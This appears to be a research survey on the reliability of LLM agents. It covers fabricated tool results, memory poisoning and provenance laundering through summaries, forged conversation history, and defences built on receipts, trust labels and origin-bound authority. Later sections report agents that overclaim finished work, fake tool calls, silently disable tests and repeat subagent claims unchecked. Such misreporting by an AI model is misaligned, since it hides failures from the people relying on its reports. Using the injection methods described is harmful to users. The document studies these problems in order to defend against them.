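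Some safeguards made results worse. Automatic retries, which many client libraries perform without informing the model, reduced the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Another safeguard came with a notice to the model that the safeguard would verify before any retry. With this notice, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, so duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

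The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so its reports would rarely have revealed the problem.

### Checking that a tool produced the result

All of these checks apply only if the agent actually called a tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted how often agents reported tool results without running a tool. Across 13 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases a model judge flagged.

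The runtime caused much of this. When a message contained both a tool request and a final answer, the runtime accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model executed no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs under this runtime and in 93.5% with a structured interface for tool calls. The rates therefore don't carry over directly to other runtimes. A runtime can avoid this problem by executing the call first or by rejecting any message that contains both a call and an answer.

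Models also invent results after a real call fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents stated a value they did not have, or made up a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the reply marked the call as failed. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state reduced dishonest answers about tenfold.

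The runtime can detect an invented call by checking its own log. If the model cannot write to this log, a claimed call without an entry did not happen.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) adds signatures to such a log in NabaOS. After each tool call, the runtime creates a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as the sender of an email. It signs the receipt with a secret key the model never sees. The model then cites receipt IDs for its claims, and a program checks the claims against the receipts. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim.

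The published signature formula does not cover the number of results or the key facts, although according to the paper, changing that number would invalidate the signature. A runtime that follows this design should sign those fields too, or recompute them from a stored copy of the output.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 without. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented sources. It also flagged 4% of the correct responses and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their rates average 87%. The planted errors may also be easier to detect than those that agents make in practice.

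A receipt records what the tool returned, so a receipt for the €480 payment would only confirm the timeout. The runtime would still have to read the ledger.

Forged results can also enter through the conversation history. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, warns that the toolkit treats this history as trusted. If an application accepts a saved conversation from a user, that user can insert a tool result that no tool produced. In the Python version, a tool call in the last message is even more dangerous because the toolkit runs it without first calling the model, so the sender chooses both the tool and its arguments.

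The documentation advises developers to build the history only from their own application's records. If that is impossible, they can remove tool calls from the end of the history until the last message contains none. This prevents the direct execution, but forged results earlier in the history still reach the model.

### Permission for writes that are hard to undo

A genuine and accurate result can still be poor grounds for a permanent change. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (Beránek, 2026) examines this problem in entity resolution, the task of deciding whether different records refer to the same person, company or thing. If an agent wrongly suspects that two companies are the same, its searches will reflect that suspicion. The pages it finds may then seem to confirm the suspicion, even though they matched only because the agent wrote the query on that assumption.

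In Beránek's hypothetical example, Acme Cloud is a brand of Acme Global, and Acme AI, Inc. is an unrelated startup. An agent reads a blog post about a partnership and concludes that Acme AI and Acme Global are the same company. It searches a trade directory and a news index and finds three items that seem to agree. However, all three trace back to one promotional announcement, and none shows that the companies are legally the same.

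Beránek lets the agent keep such material for its reasoning, marked "unverified", but applies a separate test before it can merge the records:

1. A supervisor program works out which claims the proposed change requires. Here, the records must belong to the same legal entity, or one name must be a later name of the other. The agent cannot replace these with easier claims.
2. Each claim needs evidence that has passed a check for that particular claim. Neither the agent's confidence nor the number of matching documents is enough, and items with a recorded common origin do not count as independent.
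3. The supervisor returns PASS if every claim has support and no relevant conflict remains. It returns BREACH if approved evidence contradicts the change, and UNKNOWN_EVIDENCE if support is missing or a conflict is unresolved.
4. After a PASS, the supervisor builds the changed records separately and tests them again. It saves them only if the evidence, the rules and the original records have not changed in the meantime.

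The Acme merge gets UNKNOWN_EVIDENCE, so the supervisor defers it. Legal records of a name change covering the right period could produce a PASS. A human reviewer can supply evidence but cannot simply override the result. As in the payment example, if the final write times out, the supervisor freezes the case until it determines whether the write took effect.

The test also applies to undoing a merge, because a mistake in merging two records does not prove that they belong to different companies. A runtime could use a similar test for writes to long-term memory.

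Li's experiments give some reason to enforce such a test outside the model. After an ambiguous failure, agents repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign that agents took more care with irreversible actions.

Beránek's design has no implementation or experimental results. It cannot detect a common origin that nobody recorded, and it depends on the quality of its rules and evidence checks. It may also defer too often. A system that deferred every merge would never make a false one, so Beránek proposes measuring how often the design leaves cases unresolved despite sufficient evidence.

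## Keeping the source attached in long-term memory

When an agent saves a note about a tool result for a later task, it usually doesn't save the original page or message too. Unless the note includes its source, the agent will encounter it in the later run as its own memory.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that lasting memory undermines a common safety argument. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, a designer can check each task separately for a clean prompt and authorized tool calls. With lasting memory, harmful text may already be in storage when the task begins. A stored preference can also fill in a tool-call argument without anyone rechecking it, and an old summary can displace fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

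Ding and colleagues treat a stored item's provenance as separate from its authority, meaning what it may cause the agent to do. In the 435 works they classified, they found more research on storing and retrieving these items than on governing or repairing them.

### How a web page becomes a user's habit

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give an example in which an outside instruction turns into an apparent habit of the user:

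1. **Web page.** During one task, the agent reads a page that says to resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup. The runtime fetched the page, so it knows that the text came from outside.
2. **Summary.** A model condenses the task into a note: "user workflow memory: resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup." The source disappears at this step, because the note attributes the workflow to the user.
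3. **Stored note.** The runtime saves the note. If it doesn't also save the page's label, nothing in storage contradicts the wording.
4. **Later action.** The user asks for help with a monitor. A memory search returns the note, and the agent starts the workflow as if it were the user's usual procedure.

A filter that looks for suspicious instructions may find none in a memory note, because the summary has removed the original wording. Xu and colleagues had six models write memories for attack cases based on AgentDojo. In 95.8% to 100% of cases, the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The prompt did not ask the models to track sources, so these rates may not apply to a more careful summarizer. The later attack succeeded in 5% to 49% of cases, but the mislabelled notes stayed in memory even when it failed.

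Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes two other ways an agent can lose track of where information came from. A trusted tool can repeat text that an outsider supplied, making it appear to come from the tool. Several outside items can also repeat one claim and look like independent confirmation.

### Trusting the content or the channel

A runtime can base its trust in a memory on the memory's content or on the channel through which it arrived. Checking the content works when the text has a recognizable sign of an attack, such as an instruction addressed to the model, but a plain false statement has no such sign.

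*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured this with Aegis, an open-source memory system that screens every entry before storing it. In a separate test, the screening caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections. Karunanidhi then added 360 false memories to the chat histories of LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks questions about long conversations. One misstated how many playlists a user had. The false memories made up 1.2% of the store, and the screening rejected none. Accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The screening could have caught the playlist error only if it had the right number, in which case the agent would not have needed the memory.

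Aegis labels memory entries by the channel they came from. It marks web content, tool output and other agents' entries as untrusted, and gives the user's messages a higher trust level. Whoever writes an entry can lower its level but can't raise it above their own. These labels are practical because the runtime can assign them without judging whether an entry is true. Karunanidhi argues that this also makes them an incomplete defence, since an untrusted memory may be right and a trusted one wrong.

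Aegis uses the label when it ranks memories for retrieval. The ranking score includes a weight w_s times the memory's similarity to the question, and a weight w_t times its trust level. The trust level is 0.7 for the user's conversation and 0 for untrusted content. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory ranks above one from the user's conversation when its similarity is greater by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s.

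With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this limit is 0.175. The false memories were worded so closely to the questions that their similarity advantage over the genuine evidence was 0.32. This exceeded the limit, so the default setting made no measurable difference, and accuracy was 31.7%. Changing the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

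The stronger setting also excluded useful memories. In another test, Karunanidhi added no false memories but marked the ones containing the answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the search no longer returned any of the memories needed to answer the questions. Of the model's answers, 96.2% amounted to "I don't know." This is safer than a false answer, but it leaves the memory almost useless for those questions.

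Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work in this formula, because the similarity advantage an attacker can gain is about as large as the differences among genuine memories. The experiments covered only two settings, so the conclusion about values between them depends on that argument.

The proposed alternative, which Karunanidhi has not built, is to limit how many of the retrieved memories may come from untrusted channels. The limit would have to be strict, because even without any defence the false memories filled only three of the fifteen places, so a limit of three would have changed nothing.

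### Taking the lower of two trust scores

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, combines the two kinds of trust by setting each observation's reliability to r = min(provenance trust, content trust). Hesitant wording can lower an observation's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the trust assigned to its channel. This limit is necessary because an attacker controls the wording. In a test, confidently worded false statements received an average content trust of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hesitant ones.

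Singh's memory system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. When a fact has two possible values, an observation multiplies the odds of the value it states by r/(1 − r), where r is the observation's reliability. At r = 0.5, this factor is 1, so the odds don't change. At r = 0.2, it is 0.25, so repeating a false claim lowers the probability Nous assigns to it.

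In a simulation, four trusted observations established a value. An attacker then sent false observations through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table shows how often the attacker changed the stored belief.

| Rule for updating the memory | 1 false observation | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
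| Weight by content trust alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight by the lower of the two scores | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The protection held for channels with trust ratings up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, as expected from the formula. Singh set the ratings in advance, so the test doesn't show how well a runtime could assign them. When the false claims passed through a trusted tool and took on its rating, attacks again succeeded 100% of the time. Giving the tool's output the rating of the claims' original source brought the success rate back to 0%, but Nous does not yet include the tracking this requires.

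### Summaries that cannot gain authority

Xu and colleagues built the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall to keep this information attached when a model rewrites a memory. Each record contains the text, its source, a trust level, a history of changes, risk labels and a flag for outside origin. The summarizing model writes only the text. The runtime uses its own log to fill in the fields that determine authority, so the words "confirmed by the user" in a note don't change them.

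The firewall follows a non-amplification rule, under which summarizing may not raise authority. For a claim q in a memory m, the rule is:

auth(q, m) ≤ min{auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ ∈ supp(q)}

Here supp(q) is the set of observations that support the claim. The authority levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If a note combines a user's seat preference with a booking address from a web page, the address stays external. Only a recorded event, such as the user confirming that address for that kind of action, can raise its level.

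Before each tool call, the firewall finds the memories that supplied the arguments and uses the lowest authority level among them. Looking something up requires the external level, and opening a saved workflow requires user history. Purchases, emails, deletions and password changes require the user's confirmation. In the monitor example, the PM-A011 note would still have the external level, so it could not start the workflow. If the firewall can't determine which memory supplied a value, it treats all the retrieved memories as sources.

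In tests based on 726 recorded AgentDojo runs, the firewall allowed none of 629 unauthorized actions and blocked no legitimate ones. A content filter allowed 51.8% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 22.7% of the legitimate ones. However, all of the legitimate actions and none of the unauthorized ones had a recorded confirmation, so intact records were enough to tell the two groups apart.

Tests with damaged records are more informative. When 20% of the provenance was missing, the firewall still blocked every unauthorized action but allowed only 81.4% of legitimate ones. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The firewall also depends on the memory search. With 20 distracting memories in the store and ten results per search, the search missed some confirmed records, so the firewall allowed 79.4% of legitimate actions.

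Louck's design, TMA-NM, also fixes a memory's authority when the runtime stores it, based on where the memory came from. Outside content can't authorize a consequential action, and neither can a note or tool output derived from it. Louck specified the design in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can explore their possible states.

The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a requirement that two trusted sources agree before outside content gains authority. The checker found no violations in any of the 3,270 reachable states. It found violations when the runtime failed to record origins when writing to memory, or relied on the content or on derivation links that a summary can drop. A further check supports extending the result to larger memories, although part of that argument was worked out by hand. These guarantees all assume that the origin labels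 are correct.

Louck compared the design with simplified versions of other defences on eight models. "Disguised" attacks hid their origin in one of the three ways described earlier.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Content trust | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Labels within one session | 84% | 68% |
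| Origin-bound authority (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% |

The version that keeps labels for only one session represents CaMeL and FIDES, and it treats everything in long-term memory as clean. Its failure shows the danger of discarding labels when a session ends, but provides little evidence about how well CaMeL and FIDES protect a single session. In a separate test with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores, TMA-NM lowered attack success from 50.0% to 0% and allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same as an undefended agent.

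Both designs protect an agent's actions but not its answers. Louck reports that false memories still often influenced what agents told the user, so neither design would stop an agent from reporting a wrong playlist count.

### Storing the evidence before the fact

If a runtime keeps only the summary, nobody can later check it against the original. *Eywa*, a memory system by Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, stores the original first:

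1. The runtime saves each message unchanged, with its speaker and time. An ordinary program marks exact values such as dates, amounts and web addresses.
2. A language model proposes facts based on the messages.
3. A set of checks compares each proposed fact with its source. The wording must overlap, exact values must match, the source must mention the same person or thing, and the fact must preserve any negation or uncertainty.
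4. The runtime stores the accepted facts with links to the original messages.

If a fact later turns out to be wrong, a developer can return to the source message and derive it again. In an audit, the checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, most often because the source didn't support them closely enough or the model had invented a value. About two thirds of the proposed facts contained no exact value, so their acceptance depended on the looser checks. Joshi notes that a link to a source shows only that the source supports the fact. If the user said something false, the system can still store it with an accurate link to the message.

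A link to the source may also leave out part of the evidence. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 memories that models had written from two collections of conversations. The cited passages did not fully support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. Searching the earlier conversation recovered support for about 60% of these, so rejecting every memory with an incomplete citation would discard many valid ones. After the search, 17% to 21% of all memories remained unsupported.

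In one case, a woman hoped to establish a sports academy, but the memory recorded that she was building it. A note like this can misreport its source even when the source label is accurate.

Checking memories before storage caught few of these errors, with checkers accepting 59% to 90% of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and method. More detailed checking can also reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao asked Gemma to verify four additional details, all of them true, its acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. The same change barely affected Qwen.

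Repeated rewriting adds more errors. Gemma's memories had the wrong timing in 8.4% of cases at first and in 69.7% by the fourth round. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. The increase is still a reason to derive each new version from the original messages instead of the previous summary.

### Outside information the agent needs

Suppose a company receives an email saying that a supplier's bank account has changed. An agent that ignores the email will pay the old account, while one that trusts it may pay a thief. Memory rules that limit outside content apply whether the email is honest or fraudulent.

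Singh measured this drawback by sending true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the scenarios with the most conflicting statements. The formula that stops a flood of false claims also assigns true claims from such a channel a lower probability each time they are repeated.

Xu and colleagues let the user confirm the action. In 50 test cases where the action lacked the necessary authority, the firewall blocked the first attempt and allowed the action after one confirmation. This works if someone is available to answer and checks the account number before approving the action.

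Louck's design can also accept the new account without asking the user if two independent trusted sources support it, such as the company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. Emails from outside do not count, however many arrive. Without two such sources, the user can give a single-use approval for that exact payment, as in APPA. When Louck removed the rule that lets trusted sources support outside information, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

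The two sources must be independent in practice. In Louck's tests, no attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled one source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent sources. Attacks using two services from the same provider could also get past a runtime that only counted sources. A runtime that recorded who operated each service treated the two as one source and blocked the attacks.

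Requiring a third source stopped attackers who controlled two, but it also sent legitimate actions back to the user when only two sources supported them. Louck has not measured how often routine actions have two independent sources. If few do, users will face the frequent approval prompts that Costa and colleagues warn against.

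## How far agents' reports of finished work can be believed

A developer who hands a task to an agent often reads only its final report, and a later agent may rely on that report as a record of what happened. The report is the agent's own account of its work, so even if it is true, it can't confirm the work.

An agent may falsely report success because it did not do the work, as when it claims to have read a file it never opened, or because it did the work wrongly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested only 100 results.

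An agent may also infer success from an intermediate signal. Another agent in the same study tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the program would start without hanging, but the program hung on the user's next attempt.

Different errors require different evidence to expose. Most overclaiming involves skipped work, which a runtime can detect from its own log. Finding faulty work requires testing the outcome. When an agent infers success from a signal, someone has to compare what the signal covers with what the agent claims.

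### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents claim work they did not do. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks: three on code, one on mathematical proofs and one on a software team's backlog. Each task had 100 to 519 files, in which the researchers had planted one to four defects. The prompt asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

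A file counted as read if a single line unique to it reached the agent's context, which is a lenient test. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Agents explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. They therefore misled the user in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

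In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap was the 113 proofs it had not read.

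Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The false claim did not itself cause the misses. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew that defects might remain.

These rates come from demanding reviews. The researchers chose large sets of interconnected files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

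### False claims in everyday coding work

Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They began with reports that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. By comparing 339 such claims with the records of the work, they arrived at four categories, which overlap slightly:

| Category | Claims | Example |
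|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent announced that all changes were in place, but two editing controls still lacked them |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented an untested guess as the cause of silent audio |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent said a fix was in a set of changes that had merged before the fix existed |

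In the largest category, 110 claims overstated how complete the work was, 71 promised behavior that failed under some condition, and 56 treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked.

In one case, a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) conflicted with the main version of the project. The contributor had made the changes in a separate copy of the repository. The agent merged the two versions, and the merged code passed 225 tests. The agent then uploaded the code and reported "Done." However, it had uploaded the code to a new branch of the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's copy, so the pull request was not updated.

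The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which changed nothing, then found the right repository and uploaded the work there. The merge, the tests and the first upload had all been real, but none of them showed that the changes had reached the pull request.

Because users had noticed all of these errors, the taxonomy may underrepresent those that are hard to spot. To estimate how common false claims are, the researchers separately sampled 435 work reports. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%), and three or more in 57. These claims include minor errors, so 37% is not the share of tasks that failed.

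In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems became less frequent overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers raised, and the 37.24% is a share of sampled reports, so the two aren't comparable. The studies also aren't fully independent, because Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from Tang and colleagues' annotations. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted only severe cases of misrepresented success and found them in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

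Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each checkable claim in a report with the records that preceded it. The model uses the taxonomy as a guide to what to look for. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector found 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. The two methods also differed in their instructions and output format, so the improvement may not come from the taxonomy.

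In one report, FaithDetector detected that a promised "infinite scroll" was really a "Load more" button. It also wrongly flagged a claim that an installation had created a file. The file had been absent beforehand and the installation had succeeded, but the agent had not checked for the file afterwards.

### What agents say when a task has failed

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the final state of the environment. In simulated airline and retail customer service, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs. In telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check the state, the rate was 3%. An independent observer may therefore reduce false claims, but the telecom tasks may also differ in other ways.

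On AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they gave a verdict. Those runs used older models, such as GPT-4o.

Advani also tested whether other models could separate false successes from real ones by reading the record of the run. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no model judge scored above 0.65, because confident closing language swayed them. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83, but when it flagged 10% of runs, half of those flags were wrong.

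In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) read all 45 failed runs of one model, Kimi K3, on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The agent produced a final report in 35 of them, and in all 35 it said it had verified every requirement. In three, the agent had seen a discrepancy and blamed it on something other than its own work.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to design a game console chip whose video output matched a reference exactly. It had no reference images, so it built its own model of the console to compare against. The agent made real repairs, but a small mismatch remained. It then compared frame 60 of its console model with frame 40 of the chip's output, found no difference and reported that the output was pixel-perfect. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. With a different runtime, the same language model removed the remaining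 defect and passed.

The review covered only the failures of one model in one runtime. It therefore can't show how often the same assurance accompanies a successful run, which is needed to decide how much a runtime should rely on the assurance.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both outcomes. Its agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. An agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the result. The table shows how many of each kind of statement were correct.

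| Agent | Correct success claims | Correct failure claims | Attempts with no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 54 of 57 | 14 of 15 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own runtime | 36 of 49 | 14 of 14 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30 of 41 | 12 of 13 | 21 |

Lyu and colleagues call a false success claim an overclaim and a false failure claim an underclaim. They found 27 overclaims and only 2 underclaims, so a claim of failure was much more reliable than a claim of success. All the attempts without a claim had reached a limit on time or tool calls, so a runtime should not treat a missing claim as a report of either success or failure.

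GPT-6 Astra's success claims were more reliable partly because it succeeded more often. It completed 55 of its 75 attempts, while Opus 5 completed 37 and 34. If an agent with the same habits faced harder tasks, a larger share of its success claims would be false.

### Why agents report success they have not achieved

An agent might report its work inaccurately because it has lost track of what it did. The files in OverclaimBench could not have caused this by exceeding the context window, since even the largest set took up only 76% of the smallest window among the proprietary models. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, the runtime compressed the context in only one of 63 tasks. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30% of all their episodes to lost context, but they could not determine the cause of about half of the inaccurate self-reports. These figures don't rule out the explanation entirely,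 because an agent can also overlook something that is still in its context.

Training may reward agents for appearing to succeed, since a grader that sees only the final report may score an honest account of partial work lower than a false claim to have finished. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped, but nobody has published results for the same models without it.

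Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the training tasks may have been too easy. If a model always finished the work it reported as finished, training could not teach it the difference between finishing work and reporting it finished. They tested neither explanation.

Poor self-assessment better explains the robot tasks, where agents judged the result from camera images and sensor readings. It also fits some of the proof reviews, in which agents read a defective step, restated it correctly and certified the proof, perhaps because they recognized a familiar argument and did not check the written steps. It is less convincing when an agent opens one file and reports reading 240, because the agent's own tool calls show what it opened.

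None of these counts measures intent. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by comparing the report with the transcript, which covers both lies and careless summaries. In the SWE-chat cases, the agents admitted their errors after a user objected, so the admissions don't show whether the agent had any sign of the error when it wrote the report.

Other evidence shows that carelessness does not explain all concealment. Transluce found agents that reasoned they should not disable tests, then disabled them without saying so. Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. These cases show why a runtime should keep its log where the agent cannot edit it, though they do not establish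 why agents overclaim in ordinary reviews.

### When the report comes from another agent

Delegation can make an agent's report secondhand, because the main agent may repeat a subagent's claim as its own. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. Transluce found agents that falsely claimed to have approval from review agents.

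Researchers identified verification as a weak point of multi-agent systems early on. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues derived 14 failure modes from 1,642 runs of five multi-agent frameworks, according to Tang and colleagues. The failures involved task specification, coordination between agents and verification of the work.

OverclaimBench includes a controlled test of delegation with six models. The researchers prohibited subagents in 600 runs and required them in another 600:

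| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports in all 600 runs | 276 | 183 |

Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports by a third because more reviews were complete. But when a review had a gap, the agent was less likely to disclose it. This change came from the Claude models, since the GPT models already misled the user in nearly all incomplete reviews. Explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, so the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose because more agents did not mention the gap. The main agent may not have known which files its subagents had skipped, but the experiment did not test this.

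*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) shows how information can be lost when one agent delegates work to others. The paper compares a single agent that searched the web with a main agent that had to delegate each search to subagents and received only their final answers. On facts more recent than the models' training data, the single agent averaged 75% accuracy and the delegating agent 66%. On older facts, both averaged 77%.

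In one run, a website's rules blocked a subagent from opening a page, and the subagent did not report it. The main agent kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only a little, so a runtime would do better to attach failed calls from its own log to the subagent's report.

Summaries can also drop the source of a claim. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), only 96 of 180 summaries from a weaker subagent kept the provenance that the main agent needed.

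Main agents often adopt false subagent reports, as the overreliance study found, but distrusting subagents in general also causes errors. In another of Stojanovska and colleagues' runs, a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The main agent believed that the year was 2022 and, with nothing to check the conflicting statements against, decided that the subagent was wrong.

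A better rule is to treat another agent's conclusion as a claim and require a pointer to evidence that the recipient can check. For the novel, the subagent would return the year, the address of the publisher's page and the relevant passage. The main agent should not record the year as a fact in the task state until it has found that year on the page.

The pointer has to lead to evidence for the whole claim. In the pull request case, a link to the 225 passing tests would have supported the claim that the merged code passed them, but not the broader claim "Done." Yang and colleagues recommend that a report include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. In the plugin case, the agent could have reported that the plugin started with a stand-in program but that no one had yet checked whether it started in the real one. The next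 agent would then have known what had been achieved and what was left to do.

The same rule applies along a chain of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers a case in which agent A delegates work to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. B must verify C's work. A then verifies B's own work and checks that B verified C's, using a signed statement from C that B passes on. Because a signed statement can still be wrong, A also needs access to C's evidence.

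A report that a defect exists is easier to check than a report that none do. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 had six subagents read all 221 files of a payments service and then checked every serious finding against the source code. That check can expose false findings but not defects the subagents missed.

When a subagent reports that some files contain no defects, the runtime can use the log to check which of the assigned files the subagent opened, and keep the unopened ones on the list of outstanding work. The log can't show whether the subagent understood what it read. In OverclaimBench, agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not.

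## What passing tests show and what they leave open

A runtime's log can show that an agent ran the tests it claims to have run and that they passed. Passing tests do not prove that the work is right, because a test only compares a program's behavior with what someone decided it should be. For example, a test for a currency converter might require 100 euros to come out as 108 dollars. If the person who chose 108 used an old exchange rate, a converter that uses the same old rate will pass the test and a correct one will fail.

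Software engineers call the source of a test's expected answer an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. Even with a perfect oracle, a test covers only the cases it runs.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's range() function, which crashed when given a number and an empty list. One possible patch corrects the faulty type check. Another raises an error unless both inputs are strings. Both stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the second also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP should accept. Only a test that the maintainers added with the real fix distinguishes the two patches.

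### How much a pass should change the estimate

A pass is evidence that work is correct to the extent that correct work passes more often than wrong work. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of an agent's patches are correct, and that correct patches pass a certain test 98% of the time while wrong ones pass it 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 patches, 588 of the 600 correct ones and 120 of the 400 wrong ones would pass. A patch that passes therefore has a 588 in 708 chance of being correct, or about 83%.

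Each pass multiplies the odds that the patch is right by 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3. Passing a second test with the same rates raises the chance to about 94% if the tests are independent, meaning that a wrong patch that passed the first test is no more likely than other wrong patches to pass the second.

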